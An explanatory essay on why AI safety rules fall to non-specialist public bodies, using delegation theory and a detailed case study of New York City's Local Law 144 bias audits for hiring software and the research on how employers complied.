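# Giving AI safety rules to bodies without technical expertise

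## Why technical safety rules end up with non-specialist bodies

AI safety rules are legal requirements meant to keep automated systems from harming people, such as a bias test for hiring software, a permit for a driverless car, or a duty on an AI company to report dangerous incidents. In the United States, city councils, consumer agencies, licensing offices and emergency-management departments do much of the writing and enforcing of these rules. Many of them are lay bodies, meaning public bodies that are responsible for a technical safety question but have few or no staff trained in the technology. A specialist regulator, such as the federal agency that enforces car safety standards, employs engineers for this work.

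### How the job reaches them

The most obvious cause is that no higher authority has set the rules. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI safety law. In September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating after the elections how to set limits on AI in the next Congress.

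Meanwhile, a bill to regulate AI was introduced in nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026, according to a count by CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications firms. President Trump had tried to discourage this with an executive order that told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to restrict some federal grants. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no sign that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or held back money. Congress could still override state AI laws, as would a Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Lawyers call this pre-emption, which means that a higher level of government bars lower ones from making their own rules on a subject.

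Voters want action on AI and do not much mind which office takes it. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a letter to party leaders, one senator complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Advocates who have given up on Congress turn to local governments instead. In November 2026, the Consumer Federation of America issued a toolkit telling cities and counties that they could act without waiting for Washington (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Consumer group releases toolkit urging local governments to rein in AI harms*, 2026). The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) treats Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring software, as an example of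 a city doing so.

Cities and states seldom have legal power over AI as such, but they do have power over activities that now involve it. A city that controls its streets has to make decisions about driverless cars, a state that licenses doctors about software that prescribes, and a consumer agency about software that screens job applicants. The new duty goes to whichever office already has the legal power, and that office hired its lawyers, inspectors and clerks for its older duties.

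Cost is one reason technical safety rules stay with non-specialist bodies. A legislature can add a duty to an existing office for almost nothing, whereas a new technical agency needs salaries that compete with the industry's. Delegating also shifts some of the blame if the work goes badly, and critics have long suspected legislatures of delegating for that reason. Expertise is also lacking at the top of government. Hickok and Rotenberg recall that Merve Hickok told a House committee in 2023 that the country did not have "the expertise in government" to manage what AI was changing.

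### Five tasks and what each one requires

"Regulating" a system covers at least five jobs, and a body can be good at one and hopeless at another.

Writing a safety standard requires a judgement about how much risk to accept and who should bear it. This is a question of values, and an elected council is as well placed as anyone to answer it. The standard also needs a number or test that tracks the harm, and finding one is where a lay body is weakest. A common workaround is a proxy requirement, which replaces a safety property that is hard to measure with a condition anyone can check, such as having a person in the driver's seat.

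To judge an application, a reviewer must decide whether one system meets the standard. The applicant chooses the evidence, so the reviewer needs to know what a complete file would contain and what this one leaves out. A body that cannot do this may fall back on self-certification, in which it accepts the applicant's signed statement without testing anything.

Detecting violations sometimes takes no technical knowledge. Political scientists distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which the overseer looks for violations, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it waits for the people affected to complain. Fire alarm oversight suits non-specialist bodies well when the harm is visible. Anybody can report a driverless car that blocks an ambulance, for example. But a job applicant rejected by biased software sees only the rejection, so they don't know there is bias to report.

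Lay bodies often have the legal power to demand the records needed to investigate a suspected violation, but often have nobody who can interpret them. An investigation may also require running the system, and choosing informative inputs takes skill. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that an auditor needs at least black-box access, which means being able to choose the system's inputs and record its outputs.

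Revising the rule requires knowing how the technology has changed and whether the old rule did any good. Nobody can judge the old rule unless somebody has collected results from the start.

### The standard theory of delegation

Political scientists have a well-developed account of why legislatures delegate such jobs. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare a legislature to a firm that must either make a part or buy it. Legislators can write detailed law themselves, which takes time and expertise they have little of, or they can pass a general law and let an agency fill in the details. The agency may then pursue its own aims, a problem known as bureaucratic drift. Legislators, who want re-election above all, choose how much to delegate by balancing these two drawbacks.

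Epstein and O'Halloran predict that legislatures will delegate more when the executive shares their aims, when their own specialist committee's aims differ from those of the full chamber, and when the subject is complex. Their example of a subject that legislators readily delegate is airline safety, which is technical, wins no votes for preventing crashes, and has a goal that nearly everyone shares. By contrast, Congress writes tax law in great detail because the power to grant particular tax breaks is politically valuable.

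Congress also tends to attach conditions when it delegates. Of the 257 important federal laws from 1947 to the early 1990s that Epstein and O'Halloran coded, 79% imposed requirements on how the agency made its rules and 55% required reports.

The argument that agencies handle complexity better assumes that experts staff them or could staff them. A lay body is not staffed by experts, and whether it could be depends on its budget. Expertise may not fully explain delegation in any case. Stiglitz points out in *Delegating for Trust* that it doesn't explain why Congress does not simply invest in its own capacity.

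In a simple example with made-up numbers, regulatory outcomes lie on a line. The legislature's target is 0, outcomes above it are too lax, and outcomes below it are too strict. The outcome equals the chosen policy plus a shock, which is equally likely to be +1 (the system is more dangerous than it looked) or −1 (it is safer). The loss is the squared distance from the target.

| Who decides | Expected loss |
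| --- | --- |
| Legislature, by a fixed rule at 0 | 1 |
| Expert agency that sees the shock but aims at a point *d* away from the target | *d*² |
| Lay body with the legislature's aims, unaided | 1 |
| The same lay body, with advice that is right 90% of the time | 0.36 |
| The same lay body, with an adviser who always reports "safe" | 1 |

The fixed rule always misses by 1. The expert agency cancels the shock exactly but deliberately misses by *d*. The lay body has the right aims but cannot see the shock, so without help it does no better than the fixed rule.

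Now suppose the lay body buys advice that is right nine times in ten. When the adviser reports "dangerous", the expected shock is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the body sets its policy at −0.8. It misses by 0.2 nine times in ten and by 1.8 one time in ten, so its average squared error is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. When the adviser reports "safe", the body sets its policy at 0.8 and the average squared error is the same. With advice of this quality, the lay body does better than any expert agency whose aims are more than 0.6 away from the legislature's.

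An adviser who reports "safe" whatever the facts gives the body no information. If the body knows this, its loss stays at 1. If it believes the reports are 90% accurate, it relaxes its policy every time, misses by 0.2 half the time and by 1.8 the other half, and loses 1.64, which is worse than having no advice. In this toy model, the body could catch such an adviser by counting reports, since an honest one would report danger about half the time, but real regulators rarely know how often to expect reports of danger.

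### When the agency itself is weak

Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, dropped the assumption that the agency is capable and found that standard principles of delegation then fail. Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, shows the model most clearly. A legislature passes a law that permits a range of outcomes. The agency then acts, but the result differs from what it intended by a random error of up to Ω in either direction, so a larger Ω means a less capable agency. If the result falls outside the permitted range, the agency is caught with probability γ and incurs a penalty δ.

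An agency's incapacity does damage in two ways. First, it makes policy less efficient, because results scatter around what the agency intended. This adds Ω²/6 to everyone's expected loss, where Ω measures the size of the errors. Second, it weakens the agency's incentive to obey the law. Politicians see results but not attempts, so an agency that tries to comply may miss and be penalized, while one that ignores the law may comply by luck. As long as the expected penalty is modest, the furthest any law can move the agency from its preferred policy is proportional to γδ/Ω, so doubling the errors halves that distance.

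In the model in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, a legislature has to give a weak agency more freedom than a capable one, because tight rules would not bind it. New laws also become less worth passing. Politicians in such a system have little incentive to reform the agency, so the weakness can persist.

Huber and McCarty's account applies only partly to AI. They have in mind offices where customs agents miscount imports or staff fail to turn up, whereas a city consumer agency may run hearings and collect fines well and still not understand the software. The compliance effect probably applies best one level down, with the company in the agency's place and the lay body in the legislature's. Companies have little reason to be careful if their regulator cannot tell careful work from careless work.

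### Three ways to supply the missing expertise

A third-party auditor is an outside firm or institute that checks a system or a company and reports on it, usually for a fee from the company checked. (Cen and Alur call an auditor whom the company hires "external", and keep "third-party" for those it does not hire.) In the illustration, the auditor's report is the purchased advice, and its value depends on whether it is the 90% kind or the kind that always comes back "safe". An auditor needs access as well as honesty, because black-box tests can show what a system does with given inputs but not what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice. A council without technical expertise can still make some of the design choices, such as who should carry the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test whose starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption,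 so that the system counts either as compliant until the evidence shows otherwise or as non-compliant until the evidence shows that it complies.

A borrowed standard is a technical requirement that someone else wrote and that a public body adopts, often by naming it in its own rule. Borrowing is cheap and lets a small city use the work of a large committee of engineers. But the body adopts the writers' aims along with their knowledge, and may be unable to tell the two apart. Epstein and O'Halloran cite as a warning the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, for which Congress largely let the affected industries produce the numbers. A standard can also become outdated, because once adopted it stays fixed, like the rule in the illustration, until somebody revises it.

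State support is technical work, staff, data or decisions that a higher level of government or a better-equipped agency supplies to a lay body. It ranges from a shared database to a state agency that decides the technical question and leaves the city to decide where and when. Because the helper is a public body, the city avoids relying on an adviser paid by the company. However, the helper's priorities may still differ from the city's, giving it a *d* of its own, and extensive support approaches pre-emption.

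The alternative to all three is to hire experts in-house, which is harder than finding the money for their salaries. Gailmard and Patty (2007) modelled how a civil service comes to have expertise. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, officials in the model choose whether to stay in public service and whether to put effort into learning the subject, while the politician chooses how much authority to grant them. An engineer whose only duty is to confirm that a form has arrived has little reason to stay or to learn. Even so, one or two technical staff may be disproportionately useful, because somebody has to judge whether an audit is any good.

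### The case for lay bodies, and against

Lay regulators can be useful even when specialists are available. Some of the relevant knowledge is local rather than technical, such as which junctions ambulances use or which employers in town hire through software. Voters can also remove a council that accepts a risk they reject, which they cannot do to a standards committee.

Special  regulators can be swayed by their own career interests, since some hope for well-paid jobs in industry later. Epstein and O'Halloran review research on capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Safety regulation is vulnerable to capture because it benefits many unorganised people and burdens a few organised companies. In the illustration, closeness to industry increases *d*, and an expert agency with a large enough *d* does worse than an ignorant one with the right aims. A lay body that must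 take its facts from a company can also end up serving that company, even if nobody's aims have changed.

Many small regulators can also try different rules. ABC News reported that Illinois legislators adopted elements of the California and New York laws on advanced AI and added an independent audit. But CCIA, whose members include companies that would have to comply, objects that varying definitions, duties and enforcement standards raise costs for companies working across state lines. Those costs are real, and they grow with every city that writes its own test. The experiments can be shown to justify the costs only if somebody measures the results, and measurement is the task lay bodies are least equipped for.

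## How New York City's consumer agency wrote a test for biased hiring software

In 2021, New York City gave a measurement task of this kind to a lay body. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) on people who apply for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. An AEDT is software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The City Council left the design of the test to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city's consumer and labor agency.

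### What the Council settled and what it left open

The Council passed the bill in November 2021 by 38 votes to 4, according to CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry. The law set which groups an audit must compare, how often audits must happen, and the fines for violations. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law defined a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group.

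The Council did not specify how to calculate disparate impact, what data to use, who counts as an independent auditor, or how much a tool must contribute before it "substantially assists" a decision.

DCWP also set no limit on how large a disparity may be. A year before the vote, civil rights and labor groups had urged the Council, in a letter posted by BetaNYC (2020), to require employers and vendors to measure disparities and remedy them. The law requires only measurement and publication, so a DCWP rule banning tools that scored below a certain mark would probably have gone beyond the statute.

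The Council gave no reason in the law for choosing DCWP, but the bill's history suggests one. The 2020 letter describes the bill as covering the *sale* of these tools, which is an ordinary matter for a consumer agency. The Council put the law in the title of the city code that gives DCWP its power to make rules. The law as passed, however, put duties on the employers who use the tools and none on the vendors. DCWP enforces the duties to audit, publish and notify. It refers anyone who claims that a tool discriminated to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which has expertise in discrimination law and kept its existing role.

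In its first notice on the law, for a hearing in June 2022, DCWP said it had not contemplated the rule when it published its agenda for the year. It proposed a schedule of fines before anyone had defined the audit. The same notice covered fines for restaurants that sell foie gras and cinemas that fail to caption films. A first AEDT violation would cost $375, the same as a missing caption and a quarter of the fine for foie gras.

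### Two drafts, two hearings and a final rule

DCWP published a draft rule in September 2022 and held a hearing on it in November. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but DCWP put off enforcement until April 15 because it had received so many comments (Schmidt and Hendrick, 2022, *Clarification Issued on NYC Law 144 Automated Employment Decision Tool*). DCWP published a second draft in December 2022, which drew 175 pages of written comments and 40 minutes of testimony at a January hearing, according to the legal news site JD Supra. DCWP issued the final rule on April 6, 2023, and began enforcing it on July 5.

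| Point | September 2022 | December 2022 | April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When a tool "substantially assists" | Its output is the only factor, outweighs any other factor, or overrules or modifies a conclusion | Same, without "or modifies" | As in December |
| Must developers have refined the model with cross-validation or with training and testing data? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How to compare scores | Group averages | Share of each group above the median | As in December |
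| Who is independent | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Nobody with a job at, or a financial interest in, the employer or vendor | As in December |
| Groups under 2% of the data | Ratio required | Ratio required | Auditor may omit the ratio |

The definition of a covered tool caused the most argument. Under DCWP's rule, a score can "substantially assist" a decision only if the employer looks at nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached some other way. In ordinary English, the phrase might well also cover a score that a recruiter reads alongside a résumé and an interview. The September draft included scores that modify a conclusion reached some other way, but DCWP removed that wording to make the definition "focused", according to its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*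 (2022). The December draft also limited the law explicitly to people who had already applied for a position, which leaves out software that decides who sees a job advertisement.

Businesses wanted a narrow definition, as their letters in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) show. ADP, which sells payroll and hiring software, had welcomed the September wording because it kept "supplemental uses" of machine learning outside the law. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted DCWP to go further and cover only tools whose output is the sole factor. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) records that an individual commenter, Mike Fetzer, asked it to drop "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the list of covered techniques. DCWP kept those words, which were in the statute.

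The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2023) objected that DCWP had narrowed the Council's wording. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2023) argued that the December changes weakened the law's protections further. In its full letter, CDT warned that employers could avoid the law by calling a tool's output a recommendation and having staff approve it without real review.

Some companies also thought the December wording was too narrow. At the January hearing, which DCWP (2023) transcribed, Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI testified that employers very rarely rely on a tool alone or let it overrule people. Frida Polli, the founder of the hiring-software company Pymetrics, warned in a statement that many if not most hiring technologies would be exempt. Brown sells audits, and Polli's company promoted its product as fair, so both had something to gain from a broader rule. Council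 Member Selvena Brooks-Powers, who had voted for the law and had no such interest, made the same complaint. She said human judgment always plays some part in hiring, so a strict reading would give employers a loophole. DCWP kept the December wording.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted a correction to its definition of machine learning. Both drafts covered a technique only if its developers had refined it through cross-validation (repeatedly checking a model on data held back from training) or through separate training and testing data. Nathan Mondragon of HireVue, which sells video-interview and assessment software, pointed out at the hearing that cross-validation is good practice but optional. A vendor could have avoided the law by skipping it, so the agency deleted the condition.

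DCWP, which lacked technical expertise, got free technical advice from a company whose customers it was about to regulate, and the advice made the rule broader. This is a good reason to hold public hearings. But DCWP could not count on anyone to volunteer the next correction, and Brooks-Powers urged it to hire its own experts.

### The arithmetic of a bias audit

The rule uses three quantities:

- **Selection rate** = members of a group whom the tool selects ÷ members of the group who applied
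- **Scoring rate** = members of a group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ members of the group whom the tool scored
- **Impact ratio** = a group's selection or scoring rate ÷ the rate of the group that does best

The auditor calculates these separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software selects 120 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. The ratio would be 0.8 if the software had selected 72 women.

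The ratio doesn't reflect the sample size. If the software had selected 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women, the ratio would still be 0.67. The gap is about three times its standard error in the larger sample, which chance would rarely produce, but only about one standard error in the smaller one, which chance could easily produce. Brown asked DCWP to make auditors disclose the number of applicants for scoring tools too, and the final rule requires it. Anyone with a calculator can therefore check whether a published ratio is likely to be due to chance.

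DCWP drew most of this from existing practice. The Council had taken the race and sex categories from a form on which employers report workforce demographics to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In its notice of the final rule, DCWP (2023) describes its calculations as consistent with the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Merve Hickok, a former human resources practitioner, said at the January hearing that employers had monitored impact ratios for decades and could hardly call them a new burden.

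Federal practice also includes a threshold, the four-fifths rule. An impact ratio below 0.8 is initial evidence of disparate impact, which an employer may still be able to rebut. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can flag a small difference in selection rates while allowing a large one. In a comment to DCWP, Fred Oswald of Rice University compared selection rates of 1.5% and 2%, which break the rule although they differ by half a percentage point, with rates of 76% and 95%, which satisfy it although they differ by 19 points. In the second case the tool rejects 24% of one group and 5% of the other, so a member of the first group is nearly five times as likely to be rejected.

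New York borrowed the impact ratio without the 0.8 threshold. In its June 2023 guidance, the city told employers that the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In one of the rule's worked examples, an employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit", and four of the seven racial and ethnic groups have impact ratios below 0.8, the lowest being 0.58. Local Law 144 allows the employer to keep using the software after posting the table.

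The rule's other worked example contains an arithmetic error. The table by race and ethnicity lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, and gives an impact ratio of 0.97. The table that also divides applicants by sex lists 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 172. Thirteen extra applicants cannot account for 32 extra selections. With the second set of figures, the ratio would be 0.84. The mistake appeared in the December draft and remained after the hearing, 175 pages of comments and the final revision. It has no legal effect because the example is an illustration. But a real audit could contain the same kind of mistake, and a reviewer would have to add up the columns to find it.

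### Scores without a cut-off

The federal ratio works when a tool passes some people and rejects others. Many hiring tools instead give everyone a score and leave the employer to decide how far down the list to go. DCWP had to devise its own measure for these tools.

The agency's September draft compared group averages, which is a poor method because the ratio between them depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 40 and 50 points, the ratio is 0.8. If the vendor adds 50 points to every score, nobody's rank changes, but the averages become 90 and 100 and the ratio rises to 0.9. The December draft replaced averages with the scoring rate, which depends only on rank.

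Another weakness of the scoring rate is that it uses the median as the cut-off even when the employer doesn't. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 from each group score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published impact ratio is correctly given as 1.0, a perfect result. But the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 18 come from group A and 2 from group B. The selection rates for interviews are 18% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.11.

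Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) developed this criticism in detail in *Local Law 144*. They work for Holistic AI, which sells audits and might benefit if the city required something more elaborate, but anyone can check their mathematics. Under their strict definition of equal treatment for scores, each group must have the same chance of scoring above every possible cut-off, whereas the median tests only one.

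In one example, both groups have bell-shaped scores centered on 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The averages and medians are identical, so both of DCWP's measures equal 1 no matter how much the spreads differ. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, an employer who interviews everyone above 70 would interview about 8% of the more spread-out group and 0.04% of the other.

One proposed replacement is the average of the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, from passing everyone to passing nobody. The other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both can be weighted towards the cut-offs an employer is likely to use.

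Filippi and colleagues also tested the measures on real data covering 77,460 candidates. A recruitment company had built ten models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. The researchers looked at sex and ethnicity separately for each model, which gave 20 cases. In each case, they checked whether the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's pass mark fell on the same side of 0.8 for every group.

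The two ratios disagreed in four cases. In three of them, the ratio at the median did not show a disparity that existed at the real pass mark. The clearest was for candidates of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the pass mark. Another was trivial, with ratios of 0.800 and 0.786. In the fourth case, the ratio at the median showed a disparity that did not exist at the pass mark.

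So the median was usually good enough for this company, which passed people near the middle of the scale. It would probably do worse for an employer who interviews only the top few percent. The median was clearly better than the average, which gave ratios above 0.8 for every group in all four cases, even for Black candidates whose ratio at the real pass mark was 0.70.

Filippi and colleagues accept that an employer with a known cut-off would do better to calculate the ordinary ratio at that cut-off, which needs no new mathematics. DCWP could have required this, but the rule lets many employers share one audit of the same tool, and they may all use different cut-offs. DCWP knew of the weakness in time to change the measure, but kept the median in the final rule. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) shows that Holistic AI submitted a comment in January 2023 warning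 that the measure could mislead when scores clustered around two separate values.

### What the rule leaves to the auditor

An auditor can meet the minimum requirements with a table of outcomes by group. Local Law 144 does not require even the black-box access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum, and neither the law nor the rule gives auditors a right to run or inspect the software. An auditor may do more if the client agrees. Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, another audit vendor, told DCWP that the limited requirements might make her prospective clients less willing to pay for a thorough examination.

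The data come from the company under audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm, Eticas, built software to automate the audits, report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that a company could choose data from any place and any period. The population figures in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York. They recommend limiting the data to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city.

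Some accounts somewhat overstate companies' freedom to choose the data for an audit. The final rule requires "historical data" from use of the tool, and it allows other test data only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. But DCWP did not define statistical significance or set standards for test data, and it let employers limit the period or region the data covers as long as the audit explains why. In practice, the auditor decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

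Many employers and vendors do not know their applicants' race or sex. Some statisticians would estimate these from names and addresses, but DCWP forbids this. O'Sullivan had warned that such estimates contain enough errors to hide discrimination or suggest it where there is none. The ban avoids those errors and pushes companies without demographic records to use test data or pooled data from other employers.

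O'Sullivan also pointed out that pooling can conceal bias. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for nursing jobs, and 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for engineering jobs. The disadvantaged group's ratio is 0.6 in each occupation, but across both the tool has selected 80 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, so the ratio is 1.0. DCWP's guidance does not require the companies that share an audit to have used the tool for similar jobs. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data, but its results may not be visible in the total.

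The final rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the rule's first worked example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exception because it can exclude people whom the law was meant to protect. By their census figures, men of two or more races make up 1.57% of the city's population and women 1.83%, so an audit that mirrored the city could leave out both groups. But the exception conceals less than they suggest, because the employer must still publish the number of applicants in an omitted group and their selection or scoring rate, and a reader can calculate the ratio from that rate in one step.

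The ratio also does not measure whether the tool works. A tool that picks candidates at random would probably have an excellent impact ratio. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the January hearing about a personality test called Crystal, which often produced a different profile when the same résumé was submitted as a PDF instead of plain text. She wanted audits to cover validity as well as bias, but the final rule does not require this.

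DCWP was firmer about who may do the audit. ADP and the Chamber of Commerce wanted employers to be able to use their own staff, as long as those staff had not worked on the tool. ADP argued that the AI audit industry was still young, and the Chamber argued that third-party audits had no universal standards. DCWP refused, and barred anyone with a job at the employer or vendor, or a financial interest in either, from doing the audit. It did not say what an auditor must know, and the final rule sets no professional standards for auditors, though the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, had asked for them. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and vendors may arrange audits of their own tools.

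### The case for a crude number

Much of this criticism comes from people who sell audits or would like the law to do more. DCWP had reasons to choose a simple measure, and some critics acknowledge them. Rafael Espinal, a former council member who ran the Freelancers Union, thought the agency "wise" to build the audit around an established legal concept, though he feared the narrow definition would make the law practically useless. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino consider the impact ratio an understandable choice because a company can calculate it without knowing which candidates were the best. More sophisticated measures often require that information, and employers rarely have it for applicants they rejected.

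A simple number also suits an agency with few technical staff, though the one DCWP chose is often uninformative. An inspector can check that a company has posted the required table and can recalculate every ratio in it. Rejected applicants, journalists and competitors can do the same. Checking an average over all possible cut-offs would require every candidate's score. Employers would be reluctant to publish those scores, so the public would have to trust the auditor's result.

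But they cannot check whether the underlying data are true. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small random sample of audited systems and run each one alongside its developers and auditor, to confirm that the data match what the software does. Any company might face such a check, though most never would. DCWP would need only a few people for this, but they would have to be able to operate the software and judge the results.

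## What New York City's bias audits found and what the city missed

DCWP began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, and within a week outside researchers were looking for the first audits. They had to check employers' websites one at a time because the law requires employers to post a summary of each audit but not to send it to the city, and DCWP kept no public list.

### Why a missing audit proves little

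The most systematic search took place that autumn. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a determined job seeker would, spending up to half an hour per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, the researchers recorded 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

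These counts could be too low or too high. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers learned of two more audits when they emailed the employers afterwards. But they drew their sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, so an ordinary employer was probably less likely to have posted an audit than one in the sample. Most of the other employers on the list hire Cornell graduates, and employers such as warehouses and shops may behave differently.

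About 95% of the employers had posted no audit, but this doesn't show how many were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use hiring software, or may use software that the law does not cover or that its lawyers have decided the law does not cover. It may also be waiting for an auditor, be unaware of the law, or have withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt. Compliance could have been anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 267 New York employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 that had posted audits.

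DCWP's narrow definition of a covered tool is much of the reason. If two employers use identical software, the law may cover only the one that gives the software's score more weight than anything else, and nobody outside the company can observe that weighting. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some are no doubt right, but the arrangement is looser than self-certification because an employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to sign anything or tell anyone. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool did not meet the definition.

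The law changed some employers' behavior anyway. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had avoided the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants are better off depends on what replaced the software. Human recruiters can be biased too, and Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish an impact ratio for them.

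### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, the team of six found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The lead author works at the American Civil Liberties Union, which wants stricter rules, but the team published its data and code, so anyone can check the counts.

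Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had posted an audit. More than 98% use software to track applications, according to an industry report the team cites, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap because software that only stores applications is not an AEDT. The missing follow-up audits are a better sign of trouble. The law requires a new audit every year the employer uses the tool, but the team could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports it found from 2023.

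Some of the audits did not test the tools. About 16% of the reports relied on test data rather than records of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

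Audits based on real applicants could also be uninformative. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue's tools appeared to repeat results from the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates", and all the ones they found came from a single audit firm, DCI Consulting Group. DCWP lets employers pool their data, so the practice may well be legal. But someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the company's audit is based on its own applicants.

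Many defects were visible without training in statistics. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible under DCWP's formula. This was mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as the one that did best. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, the same kind of error DCWP made in its own worked example.

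### How to read the impact ratios

The two studies seem to disagree about the audit results. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios and found only nine below 0.8, the federal rule of thumb for possible discrimination. (They also report that 96% were above 0.8, but nine out of 386 would leave 98%.) Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

The two studies differ mostly because they counted different things. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a nine-in-386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. So both studies are compatible with a market in which most ratios look fine and about half of audits contain at least one low ratio.

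A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is biased. The rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and when groups are small, that rate is partly due to luck. Suppose a perfectly fair tool selects half of all applicants whatever their race, and an audit covers seven groups of 50 people. By chance, the highest selection rate will typically be about 60% and the lowest about 40%, so the lowest impact ratio will be about 0.68. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be about 0.92.

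High ratios are no more conclusive, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing data could change a group's selection rate. Suppose the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants did not state their race. The group's true selection rate could be as low as *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) if all *x* belong to the group and were rejected, or as high as (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*) if they all belong to it and were selected.

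For example, say the tool selected 45 of 100 known members of a group, and the highest selection rate of any group is 50%. The published ratio would be 0.9. If 50 more applicants did not state their race, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 45 ÷ 150 = 30% to 95 ÷ 150 = 63%, which puts the ratio between 0.6 and 1.27.

By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because it assigns every unknown applicant to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is probably more useful.

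An auditor could narrow the range just by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, without learning anyone's race. In the example, if the tool selected 25 of the 50, the ratio must lie between 0.72 and 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this reporting, which DCWP's rule does not.

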